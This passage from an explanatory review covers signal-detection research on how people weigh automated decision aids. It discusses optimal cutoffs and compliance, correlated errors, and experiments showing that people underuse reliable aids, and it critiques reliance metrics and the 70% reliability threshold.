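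The effect on compliance can be large and lopsided. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm in the worked example, the cutoffs move from −1.32 and +1.32 to −2.82 and −0.18, and the user should comply with 99.8% of alarms but only 75% of silences. This policy is optimal, though an observer who saw the user report a signal in a quarter of the cases the aid had passed might well call it distrust of a 93% accurate aid.

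Rare signals have the opposite effect. If only one case in 21 contains a signal, the 20 to 1 odds against a signal cancel the effect of a miss being 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the best cutoffs return to ±1.32. Only 41% of alarms are right at this base rate, yet the user should comply with 77% of them. So the best compliance rate need not equal the share of alarms that are right, even for a user who can judge each case. At an airport checkpoint, explosives are far rarer and a miss is far worse, so the best compliance rate depends on how the odds against a bomb compare with how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

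The formula uses the same payoffs whatever the aid did. Meyer and Kuchar list this as an assumption, and they also assume that the user and the organisation want the same thing. A screener who would be dismissed for overruling a true alarm, but forgiven for missing a bomb that the software also missed, has different payoffs after an alarm than after silence. The best policy for the screener is then different from the best policy for the airport.

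### When user and aid make the same mistakes

The assumption that the user and the aid make independent errors exaggerates their combined performance more than any other assumption. They often rely on the same image, so both may misclassify the same harmless object as explosive. Meyer and Kuchar warn that their estimates of the benefit are probably too high for this reason.

Experiments support this. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, had people watch a system for abnormal states with the help of an alarm, while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored the same, partly different or entirely separate information. The more their information overlapped, the lower their joint sensitivity. The alarm wasn't always worth having, especially when the overlap was large, which Elvers and Elrif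 thought was the more realistic condition. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, found the same effect in groups of people without an aid. Groups of two to seven jointly judged displays of nine gauges, and their sensitivity was lower when the readings shown to different members were correlated at 0.25 than when they were independent.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derived how the correlation affects the best possible combination. They write ρ for the correlation between two judges' evidence among cases of the same kind. For a user and an aid that share the strength of their evidence, their result amounts to

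d′ of the pair = √[(d′ of user² + d′ of aid² − 2ρ × d′ of user × d′ of aid) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

When the correlation ρ is 0, the joint d′ is again the root of the summed squares. For sensitivities of 2 for the user and 3 for the aid, it falls from 3.61 at a correlation of 0 to 3.12 at 0.4 and 3.00 at two-thirds, where the user adds nothing to the aid, and then rises again. Steyvers and colleagues show that more correlation lowers joint accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to the stronger one's. When two judges share nearly all their noise, comparing their judgments reveals the noise, and a perfect statistician could subtract it. But users would then have to treat their own suspicion as a reason to be less suspicious, which is not a good policy to recommend to a screener.

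The same researchers estimated the correlation in practice by having people and neural networks name the objects in 4,800 images with added visual noise. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. By the formula, a user with a d′ of 2 who is right 84% of the time would reach 88% with an equally sensitive machine at a correlation of 0.4, and 86% with an equally sensitive colleague at 0.7. If the errors were independent, the user would reach 92%.

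A correlation of 0.4 also changes the optimal policy for the yes-or-no aid in the worked example. If the user kept the cutoffs at ±1.32, they would catch only about 12% of the aid's errors, compared with 38% if the errors were independent, because the aid tends to err in cases that mislead the user too. In 1,000 cases, they would override the aid correctly about eight times and wrongly about seven times. The best cutoffs are now about ±1.58, which make the pair right in 93.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the aid alone. The optimal compliance rate rises from 96.5% to about 99%, and the optimal reliance level from 83% to about 95%. The figure of 0.4 comes from naming objects in pictures and may not hold for other tasks. Few users or designers have measured this correlation, so they can't tell whether a user who follows this aid in 95% of disagreements is complying too much, as they would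 be if the errors were independent, or about the right amount, as they would be at 0.4.

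## How far short of the optimum do people fall in detection experiments?

In a laboratory, the experimenter can set how often signals occur, the penalty for each error and whether the aid's errors are correlated with the user's. Researchers can then calculate the best cutoffs and compare them with the ones people use. Since the 1970s, such experiments have mostly found that people move their cutoff in the right direction in response to an aid's advice, but not far enough.

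An inspector should lower the cutoff when faults become more common or worse to miss. Meyer and Kuchar cite studies of visual inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection in which people working without an aid also adjusted their cutoffs too little. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the ideal bias.

In an early experiment with an aid, which Meyer and Kuchar summarise, Murrell (1977) had participants look for a longer line among 16 lines arranged in four groups of four. Depending on the condition, a visual cue indicated either that the display might contain a long line or which group the line was in. Murrell also varied how accurate the cue was and how readily it signalled. Participants used different cutoffs after positive and negative cues, but the cutoffs were closer together than they should have been. The cue improved performance only when it indicated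 a group. That kind of cue also saves the user most of the searching, so participants may have improved because they looked in the right place, not because they weighted the advice better.

Bartlett and McCarley list several later experiments with the same result, including Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* and an experiment by Elvers and Elrif.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) got the same result with a simulated aid for telling friend from foe. In the real device, a laser on a soldier's gun queries a transponder on the target's helmet. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. The researchers compared participants' response bias with the optimal bias they had calculated for each condition. According to DRDC Toronto (2009), the Canadian defence laboratory that ran the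 project, participants struggled to estimate how reliable the aid was, and telling them the true figure led to appropriate reliance. Bartlett and McCarley nevertheless count the study among those that found insufficient shifts, so the information may have moved participants closer to the optimum without their reaching it.

At least one early study found an exception. In 1974, Ingleby had people listen for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue. They mostly gave the cue too little weight, as in the other studies. But when the cue was highly valid, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and rely on the cue, even though the sound alone was still the better source of information.

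### Sorting blue from orange

A designer can predict how well a user and an aid will do together if the user adopts the optimal cutoffs. But people shift their cutoffs too little, which could leave performance anywhere from slightly below optimal to no better than the user working alone. Bartlett and McCarley therefore measured the size of the shortfall and looked for a simple model that would have predicted it.

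Participants recruited at Flinders University in Australia were asked to imagine they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into a blue strain and an orange strain. Each sample was a speckled square of 256 by 256 pixels. In an orange sample, each pixel had a 52% chance of being orange and a 48% chance of being blue, and in a blue sample the chances were reversed. Participants pressed one of two keys to say which colour was dominant.

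The aid had the same properties as the one in the worked example, with a d′ of 3 and an accuracy of 93%. The computer generated the aid's answer by drawing a number at random from the distribution for the correct colour, not by analysing the image, so the aid's errors were independent of the participant's.

Participants had several other advantages over users at work. They were told that the aid was 93% accurate and that they were free to disagree with it. They saw the aid's answer a second before the image, and after every response they saw whether they had been correct. Everyone practised on 50 images without the aid and 50 with it. They then judged 100 without the aid and 100 with it, in an order that varied between participants.

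Bartlett and McCarley ran this task three times with different people:

- In Experiment 1, 40 people saw the aid's colour judgment together with a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". The instructions explained that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right.
- In Experiment 2, 37 people saw only the colour.
- In Experiment 3, 36 people saw the colour and the number again. They also gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each wrong one, with a running total on the screen.

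The researchers paid everyone the same 10 Australian dollars. They left out five people from the first two experiments who could barely tell the colours apart without help, though including them did not change the pattern of results.

### Seven benchmarks

Bartlett and McCarley used each participant's unaided sensitivity and the aid's sensitivity to calculate how well the two would perform together under seven models. The models range from the best possible use of the aid to a very poor one.

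- **Optimal weighting:** The user adds the aid's evidence to their own, weighting each source by its sensitivity.
- **Uniform weighting:** The user adds the two but gives them equal weight.
- **Optimal contingent cutoff:** The user knows only the aid's yes-or-no judgment and moves the cutoff by the ideal amount.
- **No/no:** The final answer is "blue" only if user and aid both judge the sample to be blue. Any disagreement counts as "orange".
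- **Best decides:** Whichever of the two is more sensitive makes every decision.
- **Probability matching:** The user defers to the aid in a random 93% of disagreements, because the aid is right 93% of the time, and keeps their own answer in the rest.
- **Coin flip:** The user defers in a random half of disagreements.

With this aid, a user who matched but couldn't judge the case would be right about 87% of the time. The user in Bartlett and McCarley's model does better because they use their own judgment when not following the aid, and that judgment is usually right too.

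The table applies the seven models to the user in the worked example, who has a d′ of 2 and is right 84.1% of the time without the aid. The last column gives the participants' average d′ with the aid minus the average that each model predicted for them, pooled across all three experiments.

| Model | d′ in the worked example | Correct in the worked example | Participants' d′ minus the model's prediction |
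|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.61 | 96.4% | −1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 3.54 | 96.1% | −0.92 |
| Optimal contingent cutoff | 3.27 | 94.9% | −0.69 |
| No/no | 3.09 | 88.7% | −0.46 |
| Best decides | 3.00 | 93.3% | −0.29 |
| Probability matching | 2.90 | 92.7% | −0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | 88.7% | +0.27 |

The no/no rule answers "orange" in every disagreement. When half the samples are orange and both parties are unbiased, those answers are right only half the time, no better than a coin flip. The rule still has a fairly high d′, because d′ measures only how well it distinguishes the colours and does not reflect that it answers "orange" far too readily.

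The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.67. The gains in the three experiments were 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58. Judging by the average hit and false alarm rates, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid.

But the aid alone was right 93% of the time. Participants would have made fewer mistakes if they had ignored the images and always chosen the colour the aid gave. Their d′ was 0.29 lower than if every decision had been made by the participant or the aid, whichever was better, and for nearly everyone that was the aid. They got about two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy available from copying the aid's answers, and none of the further improvement available from combining those answers with their own judgment.

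People seem to be better at combining their judgment with another person's than with an automated aid's. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) reports that people working with an aid whose d′ was 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. He interprets this as strong disuse of the automation.

Probability matching came closest to the participants' performance. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.22 to 0.01, just includes zero. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers who know the separate sensitivities of the user and the aid could use this model to estimate roughly how well the two will perform together. They tested it with only one level of reliability, though. It also averages the hit rates and false alarm rates of user and aid, so it can never predict that the pair will be more sensitive than the better of the two alone.

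### The unused numbers

The strength ratings in Experiments 1 and 3 made no detectable difference. The gain from the aid was 0.07 larger in Experiment 2, where participants saw only the colour, than in Experiment 1, but the interval (−0.27 to 0.41) is too wide to rule out a modest benefit from the ratings. Participants who saw the ratings still fell about 1.0 short of optimal weighting and did no better than they could have done with the colour alone.

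Optimal weighting is demanding because participants would have needed to know how the aid's ratings and their own impressions were distributed and which was more reliable, and then to compute a weighted average on every trial. Bartlett and McCarley point out that participants could have followed a much simpler rule, deferring to the aid when its rating was high and otherwise using their own judgment.

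For the user in the worked example, the best dividing line is a rating of about 0.56. This user would then follow the aid without question in 85% of cases, decide alone in the other 15%, and be right 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.9% for perfectly placed cutoffs without the ratings. Any dividing line from 0.25 to 1 gives at least 94.5%. Participants had to find a suitable value from feedback, because the instructions didn't explain how large the ratings usually were. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that participants probably disregarded the ratings altogether. Later experiments have tested other ways of presenting graded advice.

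The points in Experiment 3 had little effect as well. The gain from the aid was 0.10 larger than in Experiment 1, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.47. Points that can't be exchanged for anything are a weak incentive, and Bartlett and McCarley acknowledge that stronger incentives might work.

### What the observed cutoffs do to compliance

Probability matching nearly predicted the participants' sensitivity, but not their behavior. Someone using that strategy would defer to the aid in 93% of disagreements, and so would give the aid's answer almost every time. The participants overrode the aid much more often.

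Bartlett and McCarley estimated the participants' cutoffs by fitting the contingent cutoff model to the data from all three experiments. With orange treated as the signal, the average cutoff was −0.54 after the aid's answer was "orange" and +0.60 after it was "blue". The best cutoffs for these participants were −1.19 and +1.19. The participants had shifted their cutoffs in the right direction, but a little less than half as far as they should have.

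To see what such cutoffs do to compliance, suppose that the user in the worked example sets them at ±0.54. The best values for this user are ±1.32, slightly further out than for the average participant, who was a little more sensitive. With the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the hit rate is

Φ(1 + 0.54) × 0.933 + Φ(1 − 0.54) × 0.067 = 0.876 + 0.045 = 0.921

and the false alarm rate is

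Φ(−1 + 0.54) × 0.067 + Φ(−1 − 0.54) × 0.933 = 0.022 + 0.058 = 0.079

The pair is right in 92.1% of cases and has a d′ of 2.82. The next table shows where the mistakes come from in 1,000 cases. The user's own judgment differs from the aid's in 204 of those cases.

| | Optimal cutoffs (±1.32) | Cutoffs at ±0.54 | Probability matching | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the user overrides the aid | 35 | 103 | 14 | 102 |
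| Overrides that correct a mistake | 25 | 45 | 4 | 28 |
| Overrides that introduce a mistake | 10 | 58 | 10 | 74 |
| Compliance rate | 96.5% | 90% | 98.6% | 90% |
| Reliance level | 83% | 50% | 93% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 94.9% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 88.7% |

With the smaller shift, the user overrides the aid 68 more times than is optimal. About 20 of the extra overrides correct a mistake by the aid, but 48 introduce a new one. The compliance rate falls only from 96.5% to 90%. But when the user and the aid disagree, the user sides with the aid only half the time, even though the aid is right in nearly three-quarters of those cases.

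This user overrides an alarm once their own evidence makes them 75% sure that there was no signal, whereas the optimal threshold is 93.3%. The user therefore treats an aid that is right 93% of the time as if it were right 75% of the time.

The table also shows how probability matching could come so close to the participants' sensitivity while misdescribing their behaviour. A user who matches rarely overrides the aid, but picks the occasions at random, and most of those overrides are mistakes. A user with cutoffs at ±0.54 overrides it seven times as often, but does so when their own evidence is fairly strong, so a larger share of the overrides are right. The two end up with nearly the same accuracy, so a designer can't tell from a joint performance score which kind of user they have. The difference matters because the user with cutoffs should override the aid less often, while the user who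 matches should override it somewhat more often and choose the occasions better.

These figures are calculated from the average cutoffs, not from measurements of the participants' compliance. With the aid, the participants were right about 90% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the hypothetical user, although the two were about equally accurate without it. One likely reason is that cutoffs differ between people and perhaps from trial to trial. A group whose cutoffs vary around ±0.54 will usually make more mistakes than a user who always keeps to those values.

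### Small shifts or random deferral?

Bartlett and McCarley found that another model fitted besides the contingent cutoff model. In it, participants who disagree with the aid defer to it at random, with a fixed probability that can differ from person to person. Probability matching and the coin flip are special cases in which everyone's probability is 93% or 50%, respectively.

Each model's score falls with a closer fit to the data and rises with complexity, so lower is better. A difference of three to seven points counts as considerable evidence for the lower-scoring model. Random deferral scored 2,374 and the contingent cutoff model 2,375, effectively a tie. The no/no rule scored 4,120 and "best decides" scored 2,652, so both fitted badly by comparison.

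The two models differ in when the user overrides the aid. A user with shifted cutoffs overrides it when their own impression is strong, while a user who defers at random is just as likely to override it when their impression is weak. Telling the models apart requires knowing how strong the user's evidence was in each case, and this task provided little information about that. Every image had the same 52 to 48 mix, and participants pressed a key for a colour without reporting how sure they were. The aid was also wrong only about seven times in each person's 100 aided trials, so there were few chances to see whether someone could recognise its mistakes. Bartlett and McCarley recommend varying the strength of the signal in future experiments.

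Bartlett and McCarley favour small cutoff shifts as the explanation, for two reasons. First, random deferral fitted best when participants' probabilities of deferring were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which would mean that people had no common tendency in how they used the aid. The researchers find this unlikely. Under the cutoff model, by contrast, participants consistently shifted too little. Second, people also shift their cutoffs too little in tasks without an aid.

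The first reason is not very strong, because the narrow intervals around the fitted cutoffs show that the average participant shifted too little, but not that nearly every participant did. People differed widely in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues and by Schuler and Yang, where some followed almost every alarm and others almost none, although those people either could not check the alarms or chose not to. The link to sluggish beta is more persuasive, because people working alone adjust too little even though they have nobody to defer to.

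A later experiment suggests that people do both. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) had participants decide between signal and noise from numerical readings. The readings varied more for some groups, which made their task harder. The researchers fitted the contingent cutoff model and a model in which users defer to the aid on some trials, but the best fit came from a mixture in which the user picks one of these strategies at random on every trial.

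If the mixture account is right, telling users to give the aid more weight could correct their cutoffs only on trials where they weigh its advice against their own evidence. On trials where they defer to the aid, they already give it all the weight and so cannot catch its mistakes.

The size of the shortfall also depends on the task. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* used an abstract task in which users judged a single patch of colour. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) had participants search for targets in a more natural setting, and their performance with the aid was far lower than in the earlier experiments.

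## Does the gap close when the aid is better or the task harder?

The participants who sorted blue samples from orange ones gave too little weight to an aid that was right 93% of the time. In experiments that varied the aid and the task, the gap between people's choices and the optimal policy grew when the aid was better or the task harder, even though either change might have made people more willing to rely on the aid.

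### From nearly useless to nearly perfect

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, repeated the colour task with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids helped people tell signal from noise, but the 60% aid did not. However, people nearly matched the best possible use of the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the 96% aid.

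Users need no skill to come close to the optimum with a poor aid. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, the dissertation that includes this experiment, Bartlett (2018) explains that the best strategy with an almost worthless aid is to ignore it. The user in the worked example is right in 84.1% of cases alone. Perfect use of a 60% aid would raise this to 84.6%, so ignoring that aid would lose the user half a percentage point, compared with 12.5 points for ignoring the 96% aid. People who give every aid too little weight will therefore look efficient when the aid is poor.

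### How far the cutoffs should move

The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* show how quickly the best policy changes with the quality of the aid. If r is the share of cases in which the aid is right, and everything else is as in the worked example, the user's best cutoffs are

±ln[r ÷ (1 − r)] ÷ d′ of the user

The logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers is 0.41 for an aid that is right 60% of the time, 1.73 at 85% and 3.18 at 96%. Going from 85% to 96% requires a slightly larger change in the cutoffs than going from 60% to 85%, although it adds only 11 points of accuracy instead of 25. Going from 96% to 99% requires another change of about the same size, because the ratio rises steeply as errors become rare.

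The next table compares a user who moves their cutoffs to the best positions with one who moves them only half as far. The average participant with the 93% aid moved them slightly less than half as far. Both users in the table have a d′ of 2, and their errors are independent of the aid's.

| | Aid right 60% of the time | Aid right 96% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best cutoffs | ±0.20 | ±1.59 |
| Cutoffs moved half as far | ±0.10 | ±0.79 |
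| Overrides in 1,000 cases, best cutoffs | 384 | 16 |
| Overrides in 1,000 cases, half as far | 407 | 58 |
| Correct decisions, best cutoffs | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Correct decisions, half as far | 84.5% | 94.8% |

With the poor aid, the half-sized shift adds 23 overrides to the existing 384 and hardly affects accuracy. With the good aid, it adds 42 overrides, more than tripling their number. About 12 of these correct a mistake by the aid, but 30 introduce a new one, so mistakes rise from about 34 to 52 per 1,000 cases. The aid alone would make 40.

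This user at least moves the cutoffs further for a better aid. A user who kept them fixed at ±0.54 would be right 83.4% of the time with the 60% aid, 1.2 points below the best possible result with that aid, and 92.8% of the time with the 96% aid, 3.9 points below the best possible.

The compliance rate would rise from 69% with the poor aid to 91% with the good one, even though this user treats the two aids exactly alike, because the good aid's advice more often matches what the user would have decided anyway. A designer who saw compliance rise after an upgrade could easily conclude, mistakenly, that users had noticed the improvement.

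Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, avoids this problem by counting how often people follow an aid without checking the raw data. His meta-analysis covers experiments in which people did a second task at the same time. Unchecked compliance with alarms rose with their predictive value, with a slope of 0.74, so a ten-point rise in predictive value went with about seven more points of compliance. The slope for silence was 0.89. People also checked less as the aid improved, so they do respond to its quality, at least when checking takes time away from other work. These slopes don't show whether they respond enough, because the best rate of checking depends on how much the other work is worth.

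### Harder tasks

A harder task lowers the user's own d′, so the user has to set the cutoffs further apart, even with the same aid. For the 93.3% aid, the best cutoffs widen from ±1.32 to ±2.64 when d′ falls from 2 to 1.

Suppose the user keeps the cutoffs at ±0.54 in both tasks. In the easy task, the aid raises accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1%, which is 2.8 points below the best possible result. In the hard task, it raises accuracy more, from 69.1% to 82.6%, but the user could have reached 93.3% by simply copying the aid. The user therefore gains more from the aid in the hard task but also falls further short of the best possible result.

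A user who noticed that the task was harder would do better. If they overrode the aid only when at least 75% confident, as in the easy task, they would be right in 89.9% of cases, about 3.5 points below the best possible result. Most of the extra loss therefore depends on whether people realise how much less reliable their impressions are in the hard task.

The two experiments with numerical readings in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also varied difficulty. Tikhomirov and colleagues found a mixture of small cutoff shifts and simple deference. Either habit would widen the gap in a harder task, so a widening gap is not evidence for one over the other. For example, a user who defers in a random half of disagreements with the 93.3% aid falls 6 percentage points short of the best result when their own d′ is 2, and 12 points short when it is 1.

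*Leaving money on the table*, by Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett, Wickens and McCarley, reports the most direct test, which varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between groups. Its 127 participants, tested in 2023, did a signal detection task with and without an aid. Every group performed worse with the aid than it would have with the optimal strategy. The shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, and it reduced accuracy substantially. The researchers conclude that people underuse aids partly because they fail to depend on them more when the aid improves or the task gets harder.

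Since reliability and difficulty differed between groups, no participant could compare a good aid with a bad one. Someone who has worked with both might adjust more. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports two experiments in which participants sorted shapes into categories using information at several levels of reliability. In the first, each level had its own block of trials. In the second, the levels were mixed at random, and reliability affected performance less, while the correctness of the information on each trial affected it more. People may need several consecutive cases with one aid before its quality affects how they use it.

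That study instead measured efficiency as the ratio of performance with the aid to performance without it. By this measure, correct cues generally left efficiency unchanged, though they clearly helped in difficult tasks. This is compatible with the larger shortfall in *Leaving money on the table*, because that shortfall is measured against optimal performance, and people can gain from an aid while still leaving part of its benefit unused. Hügli and colleagues found, with professional airport screeners, that the benefit of detection software depended both on its reliability and on how well the screeners did without it.

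### Suitcases and faces

Two sets of experiments suggest that people use an aid less well when the task resembles real work than when they do the artificial task of judging coloured squares.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports three experiments in which participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of passengers' bags. A 93% reliable aid indicated in words whether there was one. The experiments varied when the aid gave its answer relative to the image, how certain the target was and how often a knife appeared. None of these changes made much difference. Performance always came closest to the coin flip model, the least efficient one considered. In the colour task, with an equally reliable aid, performance had come closest to probability matching.

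In the worked example, the coin flip is four points less accurate than matching, and matching is only about two points less accurate than the optimal cutoffs. As with matching in the colour task, a good fit doesn't mean that participants chose their overrides at random.

Border officials and bank clerks do face matching every day when they check whether the photograph on an identity document shows the person in front of them. People make many mistakes at this task when the faces are unfamiliar. Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five preregistered experiments in which participants saw the verdicts of a simulated face recognition system that was more than 90% accurate. The system improved participants' sensitivity by 0.71 to 1.28 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect, but participants never did as well as the system alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these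 data in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* and found that performance came closest to the least efficient models they tested.

In face matching, too, people and software may find the same pairs of faces difficult. If they do, benchmarks that treat their errors as independent set too high a standard for the two working together, as explained earlier. Comparing participants with the system alone avoids this problem, because a participant who copied every verdict would have matched the system's accuracy however their errors were related.

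The same pattern has appeared in sorting colours, reading numbers, searching bags and comparing faces, all tasks in which the aid offers a diagnosis. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a simulated aid for avoiding collisions at sea, points out that most earlier research on reliability and difficulty used diagnostic aids, so there is less evidence about aids that recommend an action.

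### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

A well-known rule of thumb seems to suggest instead that people trust poor aids too much. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies and estimated that an aid helps when it is right more than about 70% of the time and tends to do harm below that.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the figure of 70% reliability. Each comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from studies with several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line through the scores, which crossed zero at 70%, with a 95%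 interval from 63% to 77%.

An optimal user has no such threshold. They can ignore the aid, so having it can't make them do worse as long as looking at it takes no time or effort. When the aid is no better than chance, the formula for the cutoffs gives zero, so the user should decide exactly as they would alone. Any aid that is better than chance can help a little when signals and noise are equally common. A user who is right 69% of the time alone could reach 72% with an aid that is right 65% of the time, which is below the supposed threshold.

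So if a weak aid makes people worse, they are either giving it too much weight or losing time and attention to it. The first is quite easy to do. For the user with a d′ of 2, the best cutoffs with a 60% aid are only ±0.20, and a user who moves them more than about twice that far does worse than with no aid. Cutoffs of ±0.54 are much too small for a 93% aid but too large for this one. Users who adjust their cutoffs too little to the accuracy of the aid can therefore under-comply with good aids and over-comply with poor ones.

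The studies behind the 70% figure all gave users the raw information as well as the aid, and taught or told them that the aid made mistakes, so they could have ignored it. But when Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis, they found that the cases of harm were few and unusual.

They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They also replaced the significance scores with effect sizes, measured in standard deviations. This matters because a significance score depends on how many people took part, so a small study can score 0 even if the aid made a large difference. The fitted line was

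effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

It crosses zero at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the 95% interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation between comparisons.

All nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid came from two studies by the same research group, which used similar simulated flying tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies, the data would contain no crossover point. The table below sorts their 34 comparisons by the role of the measured task in the participant's work.

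| Measured task | Comparisons | Worse with the aid | Range of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only task | 19 | 0 | 0.13 to 6.46 |
| The main task of several | 3 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.49 |
| A side task | 12 | 9 | −2.37 to 0.97 |

When people had no other task, even aids that were right 67% of the time helped. The harm appeared only when people had something more important to do alongside the measured task. This is more consistent with divided attention than with a general tendency to believe bad aids, though two studies are too few to be sure.

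Some of the harm may not come from mistakes. A pilot with too much to do may accept a poor aid's advice on a side task to keep flying well, and a researcher who measures only the side task will record a loss. Similarly, Schuler's participants gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to pay more attention to a tracking task.

The kind of error also matters, at least for poor aids. One of the two studies compared two aids that were both right 60% of the time. The first caught every fault but gave a false alarm in 80% of the cases without one, and it reduced performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures. The second gave no false alarms but missed 80% of the faults. It reduced performance by one standard deviation on one measure and raised it by 0.4 on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The kind of error may not matter with a good aid. In a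 baggage screening experiment in Bartlett's dissertation, which used a 95% reliable aid, false alarms did no more damage than misses.

Rein and colleagues wanted a reliability threshold because the Federal Aviation Administration was considering whether to show controllers more of the output of Conflict Probe, a program that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead when two aircraft will come too close. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts. Its measured reliability depended on how many uneventful pairs of aircraft the analysts counted as cases where the program was correctly silent. It was above 72%, the top of the interval for the threshold, when they counted generously, and below 39%, the bottom of the interval, when they counted none.

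## Does following wrong advice prove that a user complies too much?

The detection experiments compare people's behavior with a calculated optimum. Most research on AI advice uses a simpler standard, comparing each decision with the right answer afterwards. Following wrong advice counts as relying on the AI too much, and rejecting correct advice counts as relying on it too little. By this standard, someone who makes the best possible use of an aid can seem to follow it far too often.

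### Scoring decisions by their outcome

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the standard into two scores. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. The scores use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the user switches to the advice.
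- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the user keeps their own answer.

Each score runs from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues call it under-reliance when a user keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice, and over-reliance when a user gives up a correct answer for wrong advice. They use "appropriate reliance" only for outcomes in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

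Many studies count how often people's decisions match correct and wrong advice without asking for a first answer. As with the compliance rate, some of that agreement would have occurred without the aid. In the worked example, where the user has a d′ of 2 and the aid a d′ of 3, a user who ignored the aid would still agree with 16% of its wrong advice, which these studies would count as over-reliance.

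The two scores together show whether people can tell good advice from bad, which the compliance rate and the reliance level cannot show. Someone who switches at random switches to wrong advice as often as to correct advice, so their two scores add up to 1. A sum above 1 means that a person switches more often when the advice is correct.

This check suggests a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake and half also saw which words had influenced the AI. Without the highlighted words, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%, so the same people also kept their first answer in 70% of the cases where it was wrong and the advice was right. They mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right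 or wrong. With the highlighted words, people kept 69% of their correct answers and 61% of their wrong ones, so they did distinguish somewhat between right and wrong advice, although the improvement in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

The researchers also described the 30% as severe under-reliance. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but they had chosen reviews on which it was right only about half the time. Participants without the highlights were right 55.5% of the time before they saw the advice and 53.9% afterwards, so they would have done better if they had never changed their answers. They couldn't have known this, because the researchers had told them nothing about the AI's accuracy. But their results show that a low score for following correct advice doesn't prove that people should follow more advice.

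### A better user with a worse score

The worked example allows a direct test because it includes both the optimal user and a user whose cutoffs resemble those of real participants. The table gives their results in 1,000 cases, with the aid right in 933 and wrong in 67.

| | Optimal cutoffs (±1.32) | Cutoffs at ±0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 924 (99%) | 876 (94%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 42 (62%) | 22 (32%) |
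| Relative AI reliance | 94% | 61% |
| Relative self-reliance | 45% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 94.9% | 92.1% |

The optimal user follows about 62% of the aid's wrong advice, nearly twice as much as the other user does, but is still more accurate. A researcher who looked only at wrong advice would conclude that the optimal user relies on the aid too much and should learn from the other user.

Averaging the two reliance scores doesn't solve the problem, because the less accurate user averages 71% and the optimal user 69%. Relative AI reliance is based on 148 cases and relative self-reliance on 56, so the average gives each self-reliance case more than twice the weight of each AI-reliance case.

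To see why the best policy follows wrong advice so often, suppose that the aid gives an alarm and the user's own evidence is at −0.5. On that evidence alone, the user would be 73% sure that there was no signal. But the aid is right 93.3% of the time, and combining the two sources gives an 84% probability of a signal. In 100 such cases, following the alarm is right 84 times and wrong 16 times, and the user cannot tell which 16 are the wrong ones.

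The effect is even stronger for a user with a d′ of 1, whose best policy is to override the same aid about twice in 1,000 cases. The user's first answer is right and the aid is wrong in 46 of the 1,000 cases. Under the best policy, the user keeps the first answer in only one of those 46, so relative self-reliance is about 2%.

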